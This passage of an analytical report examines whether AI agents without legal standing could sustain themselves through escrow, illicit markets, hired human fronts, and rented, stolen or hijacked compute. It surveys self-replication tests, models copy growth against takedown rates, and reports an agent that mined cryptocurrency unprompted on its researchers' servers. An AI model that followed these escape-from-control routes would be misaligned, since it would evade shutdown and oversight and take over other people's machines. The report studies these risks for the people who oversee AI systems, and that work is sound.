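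Salib agreed that today's economy relies heavily on reputation, but said that reputation depends on law. A company's good name is valuable partly because the company can keep what it earns. If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took all the coins in a model's wallet, the law would not stop him, because by default the coins are his. Salib also cited Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*, which describes communities that manage without courts. They tend to be small and close-knit, and their members repeatedly make small deals with the same people. Salib thinks complex economies are harder to build this way because strangers have to be able to make commitments to each other. Someone who pays $6,000 for a home battery through Amazon relies on the seller's ratings, but can also sue if the battery never arrives.

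The point about the wallet is strongest for an agent with an operator. If an agent without an operator has the only copy of its key, no owner can easily take the coins, though a hosting company might be able to copy the key. The diamond trade suggests that reputation can support larger deals than those in Ellickson's communities, but the New York club chose its members carefully. According to Bernstein, applicants needed two years in the industry and had their photographs posted for ten days so that members could object. New members paid a $5,000 fee and spent two years on probation. The fee and probation are much like the dues in the model of cheap pseudonyms, but the club also knew who its new members were.

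Filan suggested that one benefit of law is greater reliability. He guessed that his informal social arrangements work about 80% of the time. If a project needs ten suppliers and each independently has an 80% chance of delivering, all ten deliver only 11% of the time. At 99% each, all ten deliver 90% of the time. Informal promises may therefore be good enough for a single errand but too unreliable for a factory that needs many suppliers.

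Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems make enforceable contracts, chiefly to reduce the risk of conflict with humans. They acknowledge that a court could enforce an exchange of computing power for medical research but could not enforce a promise by one side not to destroy the other, because the victims might not survive to sue.

### Escrow and smart contracts

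Traders who do not trust each other can hand the money to someone else until both have done their part. This is called escrow. For the agent's machine parts, it would work as follows:

1. The agent sends $2,000 to an escrow service.
2. The service confirms that it has the money, and the supplier ships the parts.
3. The agent reports that the parts are in order, or lets the time for complaints run out.
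4. The service pays the supplier. If the agent complains, the service decides who gets the money.

The agent and the supplier no longer need to trust each other, but both have to trust the escrow service. Suppose it holds $200,000 in deposits and earns $4,000 a month in fees. With δ = 0.99 per month, its future fees are worth $400,000, so by the condition for an honest front it does better to stay honest. If there is also a 5% chance each month that the service has to close, the fees are worth only about $67,000, and it would gain more by stealing the deposits. Escrow services on illegal markets face this temptation to steal. A lawful service can usually expect to last longer, and a firm could sue it for stealing a deposit.

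A smart contract can hold the deposit instead of a person:

1. The agent and the supplier agree on a program that will pay the supplier $2,000 if a stated condition holds, and will otherwise return the money after 30 days.
2. The agent sends the money to the program's address on the blockchain. If the program has no flaws or special exceptions, neither side can withdraw it early.
3. The supplier sees the deposit on the public ledger and ships the parts.
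4. The program receives evidence that the condition holds.
5. The program pays the supplier automatically.

This protects the supplier from an agent that does not want to pay, without a court or an escrow company. The weak point is the fourth step, because the program can only check data on the blockchain. It can confirm that a date has passed or that two numbers multiply to a third, and it can swap one token for another in a single transaction, so both transfers happen or neither does. It cannot check whether a crate has reached the workshop or whether it contains machine parts.

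For such facts, the program relies on an oracle, a person or service that reports outside events to the blockchain. A courier's tracking data could show that a crate arrived, but somebody still has to open it to check the contents. The oracle can also lie for money. If five inspectors vote and each would lose future fees worth $200 by lying, a supplier could bribe three of them for a little over $600 and collect $2,000 for a crate of bricks. More inspectors or higher fees would prevent this, but would also make the deal more expensive.

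Smart contracts are also rigid. Many of the companies Macaulay studied did without courts because they were willing to cancel an order or renegotiate when circumstances changed. A smart contract returns the money on day 30 even if a strike delayed the supplier, unless the programmer allowed for strikes. One compromise is to give the agent, the supplier and an arbitrator one key each, and let any two of them release the money. The arbitrator can then use judgment, but could also collude with one side.

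### Small purchases, loans and land

Reputation and escrow work best for small, repeated deals whose results both sides can check quickly. For example, a server that costs $10,000 a month costs about $14 an hour, so if an agent pays by the hour, a dishonest host can take about $14 before the agent notices the server is not running. Agents could buy data or short pieces of code in a similar way. A firm's right to sue would add little in these deals because nobody goes to court over $14.

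Credit is much harder, because a borrower can disappear with the whole loan. A smart contract cannot recover the money, so lenders on blockchains usually require a deposit worth more than the loan. An agent might have to lock up $15,000 in bitcoin to borrow $10,000 in stablecoins. This helps an agent that needs dollars and doesn't want to sell its bitcoin, but not one that has no savings. A firm can borrow against a building or its future income, because the lender can go to court if the firm stops paying.

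Long-term investments create a similar problem. Suppose a manufacturer builds a $1 million machine that only one agent can use. The agent can then refuse to pay more than half the price, because the manufacturer has no other buyer. If the agent pays in advance, the manufacturer can keep the money and build nothing. Instalments help less than they do with server time, because half a machine may be worth nothing to either side. Two sales managers who sold special industrial machines told Macaulay they could take no chances with their contracts because each machine tied up so much of their firms' capital.

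Even perfect trust between buyer and seller is not enough to secure ownership of land. They can exchange a token that represents a building, but a court deciding who owns the building will generally follow the land register. The agent would therefore still need a front that the register could name as the owner.

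## Illicit markets: how large outlawed businesses grow and whose protection they need

Illegal businesses have always had to manage without courts, bank loans or police protection, so their history shows how large an organisation can become outside the law. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because the police look for drug dealers, whereas nobody would have much reason to look for an agent without legal standing that sold translations.

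### Why illegal firms usually stay small

In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter found that many small businesses, often short-lived, ran illegal gambling and moneylending in New York in the mid-1970s. He drew on police files, confiscated records and interviews with prosecutors and informants, and rejected American officials' long-standing claim that the Mafia controlled these markets through violence and bribery. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices and failed because it could neither identify all its competitors nor force them to join.

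Reuter explained this pattern in *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985). Police usually let a junior offender go free in return for evidence against a senior one, so any employee who knows the owner can send him to prison. A careful heroin wholesaler hides his name from the people who dilute the drug. He might tell his closest assistants nothing more than to wait in a certain café on Thursdays for instructions. These precautions keep work groups small and make them expensive to manage.

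Illegal firms also have trouble borrowing. A bank lends to an airline because it can read audited accounts and repossess the planes. An illegal business keeps few records, no reputable auditor would check them, and no court would help a lender recover the collateral. If the police arrest the owner, there may be no business left to repay the loan. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, cites a RAND estimate that the untaxed price of marijuana might fall by as much as 80% if producers could work openly at industrial scale. Some of that drop would presumably come from producers no longer charging for the risk of prison, rather than from their larger scale.

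Reuter allowed for an exception where a single police force has uncontested control and can sell one business the right to operate and shut down its rivals. A Senate committee gave a similar account of bookmaking in Miami in 1951, where control rested on corruption and a monopoly of the wire service that bookmakers needed. Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, still maintained that criminal organisations are less profitable and less powerful than films suggest, although in some places they control markets as a state would.

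### How the same limits would affect an AI system

An AI system that does its own work has few employees who could inform on it. If each employee has a 2% chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64% in a firm with 50 employees and about 10% in a firm with five. Copies of a program are also more dependable than many criminals. Reuter mentions an undercover policeman who rose quickly in an illegal lottery business because he turned up on time.

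The agent's fronts, hosts and suppliers could still talk to the police. A seized server may also give the police more evidence than any clerk could, because it can contain the records of the whole business. The agent could give each copy of itself only part of the records, as the heroin wholesaler does with his assistants, but the copies would then find it harder to coordinate.

An AI system would be better able than a human founder to keep an illegal business going. Reuter observes that an illegal firm has little value without the person who created it. If the police shut down one copy of an agent, another could carry on from a backup and use the same cryptographic key to show customers that it is the same business.

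The lack of credit and enforceable contracts would limit an AI system almost as much as it limits a dealer. Without loans, the system can grow only by reinvesting its profits. If it starts with $100,000 and earns 5% a month, it will take nearly eight years to reach $10 million.

### Buying protection and governing without a state

Some outlaws pay others to enforce their agreements. The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that the mafia's main business is selling private protection. In one of his examples, a cattle breeder and a butcher each expect the other to cheat, so both pay a third man a percentage to guarantee the sale. The guarantee works because the third man has a reputation for violence. He benefits if some distrust remains, because traders who trusted each other would not need him.

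An AI agent could hire such a guarantor but would have no protection against him. If he can frighten a supplier into delivering, he can also frighten the agent's front into handing over the workshop. A firm in a well-governed country can call the police when someone demands protection money.

Pirates were outlaws who enforced their own rules, as the economist Peter Leeson described in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007). Crews in the early eighteenth century averaged about 80 men. They elected their captains and could remove them. A separately elected quartermaster controlled food, plunder and minor punishments, so the captain could not easily abuse his position. Written articles fixed each man's share and the compensation for injuries.

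Copies of an AI system might govern themselves at least as well as pirate crews did. But the pirates' rules applied only on board, and crews still needed harbours to repair their ships and sell stolen goods. Many used Nassau in the Bahamas until 1718, when a new British governor arrived with warships and an offer of pardons.

### Darknet markets and exit scams

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through anonymising software, mostly to trade drugs. The site usually holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive, and buyers rate the sellers. The European Union's drugs agency and Europol examined more than 100 of these markets in *Drugs and the Darknet* (2017) and found that they lasted just over eight months on average. Many ended in an exit scam, in which the operators close the site and take the money held in escrow. The operators of a market called Evolution took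 about $12 million this way in 2015.

The condition for an honest front helps explain these thefts. If markets last eight months on average, each has about a 12.5% chance of closing in any given month. With δ = 0.99, the operator's future fees are then worth only about seven and a half months of income, so the operator gains by stealing once the deposits exceed that amount.

Dark web trade outlasts individual markets. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2020), Abeer ElBahrawy and colleagues studied 24 unexpected market closures and found that users quickly moved to the remaining markets. An AI agent could do the same if it kept little money in any one market, but it would have to rebuild its reputation each time.

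Hydra, a Russian-language market, was an exception. It ran from 2015 to 2022 and received about $5.2 billion in cryptocurrency, according to American prosecutors. German police shut it down by seizing its servers in Germany. A Russian court later sentenced its founder to life in prison, so it is hard to say how far Russian officials had tolerated the business.

### Guarantee markets on Telegram

The strongest evidence that outlawed businesses are not always small comes from Chinese-language "guarantee" markets, which operate mainly in Telegram chat groups. Tom Robinson, a founder of the blockchain-tracing company Elliptic, describes them in RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026). Merchants sell stolen data, technology and money-laundering services, mostly to people who run online scams. Many of these scams use forced labour, and Robinson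 cites an estimate that compounds in Southeast Asia hold 300,000 trafficked workers.

Each merchant leaves a deposit with the market. If the merchant takes a customer's money and delivers nothing, the market can compensate the customer from the deposit. The market thus settles disputes as a court would, and can easily enforce its decisions because it already holds the merchant's money. The markets also restrict where merchants trade. One fraud group stopped trading on a market called Dabai before it opened on another, Xinbi, because merchants may use only one market at a time, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026).

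These markets have been far larger than the best-known darknet markets. Robinson puts Silk Road at $216 million and AlphaBay at about $1 billion. The figures below for Huione and Tudou are also his, and those for Xinbi come from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*.

| Market | Started | Total volume | Position in late 2026 |
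|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | 2021 | at least $31 billion | closed in May 2025 |
| Tudou Guarantee | 2023 | $14.6 billion | closed in early 2026 |
| Xinbi Guarantee | about 2022 | over $24 billion | apparently offline from September |

The volumes are not profits, and counting methods differ. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) puts Xinbi's volume at more than $36 billion, but only $17 billion of that was incoming, so the larger figure probably counts many sums twice, when they arrive and when they leave.

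Reuter's argument is stronger than it appears from these totals. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors in September 2026. Robinson had put its daily volume at $35 million earlier in the year, which is about $7,600 a day per vendor. The vendors were mostly small, as Reuter would expect, and the market grew large by guaranteeing their deals. An AI agent could similarly stay small and pay a larger organisation to enforce its deals, but it would have to trust that organisation with its deposit.

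Money launderers are among the main users. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion that criminals laundered on blockchains. The networks had grown from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026) reports that they rely on guarantee markets for escrow. Chainalysis's estimate for these networks is much lower than TRM's $103 billion, which covers escrow services and underground banks more broadly.

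### What closed the markets

In May 2025 the US Treasury began to designate Huione Group, the owner of the largest market, as a "primary money laundering concern". Telegram then banned thousands of the market's channels, and Huione announced that it was closing. The group had prepared by buying 30% of Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026), and it encouraged merchants to move there. It had also issued a stablecoin that it claimed nobody could freeze, Lawfare reported, but the guarantee markets kept using Tether's USDT.

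Tudou closed in early 2026. Robinson attributes the closure to pressure from the Chinese police, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* links it to American and British sanctions. Both may have contributed. Tudou's gambling business was still running when its Telegram groups began to close.

Xinbi survived longer. Telegram had also banned its channels in May 2025, but Xinbi opened new ones, and its daily inflows nearly doubled by December. Telegram then declined to act again, arguing that such markets gave Chinese users a way around capital controls. Britain imposed sanctions in March 2026, but Xinbi kept trading.

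On 9 September 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Xinbi and on the developers of its payment and messaging apps, obtained a warrant for its Telegram channels, and seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help. Telegram banned the market again. The seized money equals about a day and a half of trade at the rate Robinson had reported, and a market of this size could probably replace it. The freezes may do more harm by making merchants afraid to leave deposits. Elliptic said this uncertainty "undermines the core mechanism" of the markets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*.

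Xinbi told its users that it would switch to a harder-to-seize stablecoin. Robinson expected it to try to relaunch, and dozens of similar markets remained. The evidence suggests that a large market needs tools many people already use, such as Telegram and USDT, and that the companies behind those tools can close it when they choose. But closing one market does not end the trade, since merchants can move to another.

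### Where the lasting businesses were based

Huione was a Cambodian conglomerate that operated openly, and its payment arm had physical outlets across the country. According to Robinson, the conglomerate had close links to Cambodia's ruling family. Elliptic estimates that the payment arm received at least $103 billion in cryptocurrency. Such a business could hardly have operated for years without some tolerance from officials, though family links do not prove that anyone in government ordered the police to leave it alone.

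There is also evidence that the scam industry has political connections. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Kok An, a Cambodian senator, and what it calls his criminal network. Sanctions rest on the government's own findings, not on a criminal conviction. A protector can also be a non-state armed group. According to an affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice cited, one scam compound in Myanmar was affiliated with such a group, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army. TRM thinks Xinbi probably operated from the border region of Myanmar, Thailand and Laos, where central governments have limited control in some areas.

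If Huione had Cambodian protection, it did not last. In January 2026 Cambodian authorities arrested Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that American officials accuse of running scam centres, and sent him to China. Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, followed in April. Chinese officials describe Huione as a Prince Group subsidiary. In June the U.S. Department of Justice seized a cloud computing account that Huione's subsidiaries used to run part of their systems. Even with offices in Cambodia, the company had depended on computers that American authorities could reach.

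Some of these businesses also registered companies in countries whose laws they broke, but registration gives a state little power over a business if its owners and money are elsewhere. Xinbi had a company in Colorado, which became "delinquent" after failing to file reports, according to ITC.ua's *Вперше в світі накладено санкції на найбільший китайський криптовалютний хаб* (2026). The payment processor Cryptomus gave an address in Vancouver. Canada fined it C$176 million for breaking money-laundering rules, but an investigator quoted in Krebs on Security's *U.K. Sanctions Cryptomus for RU Money Laundering* (2026) says the fine could not be collected. Cryptomus launched a parallel service and kept processing payments until Britain imposed sanctions in October 2026, on the grounds that it benefited the Russian state.

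### Escaping every state or relying on a permissive one

People who cite these markets as proof that an AI system could live outside the law may mean that it could do without any state's tolerance, or that it could escape some governments by depending on a more permissive one. Darknet markets are closer to the first case, since their operators typically hide from the police wherever they live, and most of these markets were small and short-lived. Huione grew much larger in a country where it could open shops. However, the sample favours businesses that became big enough to notice and leaves out any small operation that hid successfully.

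When an outlawed business moves under the protection of a permissive state, one of the three measures of anchoring falls and the other two rise. Other states lose reach, at least over the people and property inside the country. The business depends more on the protecting state, because it may find no other government willing to take it in. Its stake in the country also grows as it acquires buildings, licences and friends that it would lose by leaving.

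A short calculation shows how much such a patron could charge. Let t be the monthly payment that the patron demands, r the payment that a rival patron would accept, and M the one-off cost of moving. Staying costs t/(1−δ) in today's money and moving costs M + r/(1−δ), so the agent stays as long as

t ≤ r + (1−δ)M

If a rival would accept $20,000 a month, the cost of moving (M) is $1 million and δ is 0.99, the patron can demand up to $30,000 a month. M is low for an AI system that already has copies and money abroad, because software is cheap to move. M is much higher for one whose processors are in the patron's country, because the patron can keep them. If no other state would accept the agent, the patron can take nearly everything it earns beyond its running costs.

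A patron could also ask the agent to break into foreign networks, spread propaganda or watch the patron's opponents, and to leave the patron's own citizens and companies alone. The agent would find it hard to refuse a government that could cut off its electricity, and it could not appeal to a court if the government broke their agreement.

A government protecting an AI system could demand a copy of it. A government that protects a gangster needs his continued cooperation because it cannot duplicate his skills and contacts. But if it had a copy of an AI system's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and could train or force the copy to obey, it might get the same work from the copy and have little reason to keep protecting the original. The system could keep its weights secret by running on machines outside the country, but the owners of those machines would then have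 to protect the secret too.

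## Computing power: renting, stealing and losing the machines an AI runs on

A government that shelters an AI system has the most control over it when the system's machines are in the government's own territory. Compute, meaning the processors, memory and power an AI system runs on, is the only input the system cannot do without even briefly.

A firm can survive the loss of its office and computers. If the building burns down, the firm still owns its land and patents, and its staff can work from home while the insurer pays for repairs. But an AI system stops as soon as its last machine loses power, even if its wallet holds a million dollars.

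But an AI system can move much faster than a firm. At one byte per parameter (the numbers that make up a model's weights), a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can send abroad in a little over two hours, while a manufacturer would need months to move a factory.

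A stored copy is not enough, however, because it does nothing until someone starts it. An operator can restart an agent from a backup, but an agent without an operator has to keep at least one copy running at all times, or pay a front to start another if it stops responding. The front could take the money and never start the copy.

### Earning enough to pay the host

An agent can rent machines, have a front buy them, or take over other people's machines without permission. If it rents, it needs a steady income. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence that an agent could reach:

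- Level 1: a sponsor supplies the accounts and the machines, and can stop the agent by closing them.
- Level 2: the agent pays its own costs but still runs in one place, so its host can switch it off however much money it has.
- Level 3: the agent also starts copies on other machines, so the loss of one machine does not end the whole line.
- Level 4: the agent also changes its own code and methods when a platform bans it or a source of income dries up.

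An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs are running the model (C_inf), outside tools (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), transaction fees (C_tx) and failed attempts (C_retry).

An AI that rents its computing power may have thin margins. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model around the clock would have cost the agent about $168 that week, leaving about $32 for everything else. The income also came through a platform, and platforms normally want to know whom they are paying.

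Even an agent that covers its costs on average can run out of money. Suppose it pays $10,000 a month for its server and earns $16,000 in a good month and $6,000 in a bad one, with each equally likely. Its average profit is $1,000 a month. If it starts with $7,000 in savings, two bad months in a row leave it $1,000 short, so it has a one in four chance of missing a payment within two months. A firm could take out a loan to get through the second month, but an agent without legal standing would find it hard to borrow.

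Competition makes the problem worse. If a program can translate documents profitably, other people can run the same program, and they can sign contracts and accept bank transfers. Their competition will push the price of translation down towards the cost of running the program. An agent without an operator also has to pay for fronts and currency exchange, though it saves on tax and doesn't have to pay a profit to an owner.

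There is little good evidence about what agents can earn. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, including 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite results showing that the best agents in 2025 completed about 2.5% of these projects to a professional standard. Agents have become much more capable since, so this figure is a poor guide to late 2026. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent doesn't have to be good at every kind of work. It could support itself with one narrow service, or run only when business is good.

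In February 2026 developers publicised two agents as steps towards self-sufficiency. Automaton, from a project called Conway, was supposed to pay for its own operation, and an agent built on the software OpenClaw reportedly bought a server with bitcoin. Both accounts come mostly from the makers. The purchase would show that an agent can spend bitcoin on compute, but not that it can earn any. Most of the agents with their own wallets that Qu and colleagues reviewed had a single source of income, typically the sale of "meme coins", crypto tokens based on a joke or a fad, which may leave an agent without money when the fad passes.

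Marino and Juels describe an Alibaba researchers' agent that mined cryptocurrency unprompted on the researchers' own training servers. The researchers noticed after a firewall at their cloud service raised an alarm. The case is good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without instructions, but weak evidence that it can sustain itself, because the agent never had to pay for the machines and the people who ran them could stop it.

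### What hosts know about their customers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the world's cloud market. They normally require a payment card and can close an account that breaks their rules. Smaller companies ask for less. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and they expect more cloud companies to accept it.

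In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks check theirs. Such a rule would make it harder for an AI agent to rent machines directly. When Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models in 2025, the models could rent cloud machines but struggled with identity checks.

A front could pass the check for an AI agent, and would have little to steal. If the agent pays $10,000 for a month in advance, the front can gain at most $10,000 by cancelling and keeping the refund. Under the honest-front condition, a wage of $100 a month is enough to prevent this if δ = 0.99 and the arrangement is stable.

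Customer checks would therefore do more to help a state trace an agent after a crime than to stop the agent from renting a server. The host could give the police the front's name and preserve the contents of the machine. Police do seize machines and accounts from hosts when a case is serious enough, as they did with the servers of the darknet market Hydra and the cloud account of Huione's subsidiaries. But a host has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and attracts no complaints.

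Some agents need two hosts, one for their own files and one for the model they use. *Personality self-replicators*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, deals with agents like OpenClaw, whose instructions and memories fit into a few text files. Such an agent can copy itself in seconds, but the files contain no model, so each copy has to send its requests to a model that someone else runs, probably one of the leading commercial models at first. The company that runs the model can refuse all of the copies at once if it recognises them. The copies could switch to another company. They could also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but they would then have to find machines large enough to run it.

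### Tests of self-replication

An agent must copy itself before it can escape a host that wants to shut it down. Researchers have tested whether agents can copy themselves mostly by telling them to, so the results don't show whether an agent would try it unasked.

Black and colleagues built RepliBench, one of the first large tests of AI self-replication, at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a secured system, setting the model up on new machines, and keeping it there. They concluded in 2025 that the models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. The models were better at obtaining compute than at setting up copies that lasted.

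UK AISI used simulated payment companies and cloud providers in its tests where possible. In its view, a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, though one that can do them all may still fail to combine them.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI-safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could break into a vulnerable machine on a test network, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that this was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication by AI.

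| Model | What it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen weights | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen weights | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own weights | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own weights | 6–19% |

An earlier Claude model, Opus 4, had succeeded only about 5% of the time in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Progress was evidently fast, but the Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot read their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen, a family of open-weight models. The 81% therefore applies only to the first copy, which is a Qwen model and would have to make the next one with Qwen's abilities.

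A low success rate matters less for software, which can make many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 98%. But the failures may alert whoever is watching the network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

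The replicator also needs somewhere to run. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a university prototype that runs its model on the processors of machines it has taken over, so it doesn't have to pay for hosting.

### Fifteen television boxes

The strongest argument that an AI system could do without data centres comes from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. Zhou and Freeman warn that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices.

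As one part of a larger test, researchers bought fifteen Android TV boxes for about $55 each to see whether such devices could run a useful AI model. No single box had enough memory for the 26-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, so each held two of its layers and passed its results to the next box. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 400-word email would take about 23 minutes.

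Researchers also tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine device types. When it could pass notes from one generation of copies to the next, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The ability to adapt to new hardware is an advantage over ordinary malicious software, which usually works only on the devices its author prepared for.

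The third experiment tested whether an agent could spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five runs. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when carrying out the whole sequence.

Zhou and Freeman deliberately made the spreading test easy. The simulated devices accepted commands without a login, and the researchers describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reports an objection from Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, that the capable model, GLM-5.2, ran on separate servers during the test. GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on the devices but did not move to them itself.

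This objection is fair, but Zhou and Freeman do not claim that a replicator already exists. So far, only models too large for the devices can complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, a small model would only have matched GLM-5.2 on a test without passwords.

A copy spread over fifteen boxes would also be fragile. If each box has an independent 2% chance of being unplugged on a given day, the copy has a 26% chance of losing at least one box that day. Without spare boxes, it would have to find a replacement and load the missing layers before it could continue.

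### When copies outrun removal

Qu and colleagues' condition for level 3 is that copies start faster than others take them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Suppose the number of copies doubles every five days. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and setting up the model alone took the larger of their small models between 71 and 150 hours. The daily growth rate is then ln 2 / 5 = 0.139, or 13.9% with continuous compounding. If defenders remove copies at a daily rate d, the number after t days is

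N(t) = N(0) × e^((0.139 − d)t)

| Removal per day | What happens to the number of copies | 1,000 copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| none | doubles every 5 days | 64,000 |
| 10% | doubles about every 18 days | about 3,200 |
| 15% | halves about every 61 days | about 710 |

A modest increase in removal can therefore decide whether the population grows or dies out. Real defences have achieved removal rates both above and below the level needed to stop growth. When internet providers cut off customers infected by Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices that appeared in 2016, until they cleaned their devices, 92% of infections were gone after 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice, as La Nouvelle Tribune reports from Anthropic's study. If the infections disappeared at a steady rate, the removal rates were about 18% and 9.6% a day. Copies that would otherwise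 double every five days would double about every 16 days at the lower rate and halve about every 17 days at the higher one.

Removing an AI system may be harder than this. Mirai disappeared when a device restarted, whereas an AI system could store its weights on the device and start again. Some providers would also not cut off their customers, and copies could keep multiplying on those networks.

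Defenders would have some time to respond. Kimwolf, a more recent network of hijacked devices, included more than two million, most of them Android TV boxes. At fifteen boxes per copy, a network that size could hold about 133,000 copies. A single copy would need 17 doublings to fill it, which would take about 85 days if each doubling took five days.

An AI agent spreads much more slowly on rented machines than on stolen ones, because it has to pay for each new copy out of earlier profits. Suppose a copy makes a profit of $1,000 a month and needs $10,000 to start another. The number of copies then doubles every ten months at best, growing by about 7% a month. If hosts shut copies down faster than that, the copies eventually die out. An agent trying to spread quickly therefore has a reason to steal compute, but stealing gives the machines' owners and the police a reason to remove it.

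Copies can also fail together if they share a wallet. Qu and colleagues expect that many early agents would share one with their developer. If a stablecoin issuer froze a wallet shared by ten copies, none of them could pay its rent, even if each had a different host. Ten copies with separate wallets and hosts, each with an independent 5% chance of losing its host in a given month, would almost never all stop at once.

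### Small models and frontier models

People disagree about whether states could stop a replicating AI partly because they have different AIs in mind. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts say that the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and that moving that much data through a monitored network would look suspicious. One of them says it is "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because it needs too many resources. Ladish's warning is more plausible for smaller models, which can run on many more machines.

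Household devices add up to little computing power. Anthropic estimates, according to Centrum.cz, that the 133,000 copies on a network of Kimwolf's size would together have at most about as much as 40 H100s, a type of processor common in AI data centres. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, 40 of them cost $73,000 a month, which many ordinary companies could afford. The largest data centres have more than 100,000 such processors.

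The 40 processors would still be enough for some harmful work. A replicator could send fraudulent messages or look for other weakly protected devices, neither of which requires quick answers. It would do badly at work that needs long reasoning. A copy generating 0.39 tokens per second would need about 30 days to finish a programming job that takes a million tokens. Many copies could finish sooner only if they could divide the job.

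A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, needs better hardware, though a single copy may need less than people assume. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would fit in the memory of 13 H100 processors, which have 80 gigabytes each. The processors would draw up to 700 watts each, or about 9 kilowatts in total, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so a government could not find one copy from its electricity use. The processors for ten thousand copies would draw more than 90 megawatts. A site of that size needs a large grid connection, cooling equipment and staff, and the state can inspect it, tax it or cut off its power.

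Even if states shut AI systems out of most of the world's processors, some copies could therefore still run. Suppose there are ten million H100s, and inspections and customer checks keep agents without operators off 99% of them. The other 100,000 could run about 7,700 copies of the trillion-parameter model. That is far more than the household devices could support, but the agents would have to outbid other customers for the processors or steal time on them. Qu and colleagues similarly think that central control affects how common such agents become but not whether they exist. They add that even rare ones could do a lot of damage, as some early computer viruses did.

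Customer checks don't yet seem close to 99% coverage, since some services accept cryptocurrency and people with genuine documents can be hired as fronts. States have more control over the weights of the most capable closed models, because these are mostly on servers belonging to the developers or their cloud partners. An outside agent would have to steal the weights to run its own copy. Anyone can already download open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, and no state can take back every copy.

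An agent with few processors would also struggle to stay competitive. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one, so an agent with 40 H100s could not train its own successor. It could replace its model with a better open-weight one, as long as companies kept publishing them.

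## What a state can threaten or offer an AI without rights

A state that cannot switch off every copy of an AI system may have to influence how the system behaves. States influence firms by threatening things they value, such as money, licences and customers. A firm can also contest the threat in court, which gives it a reason to stay within the law even when it thinks the state is wrong.

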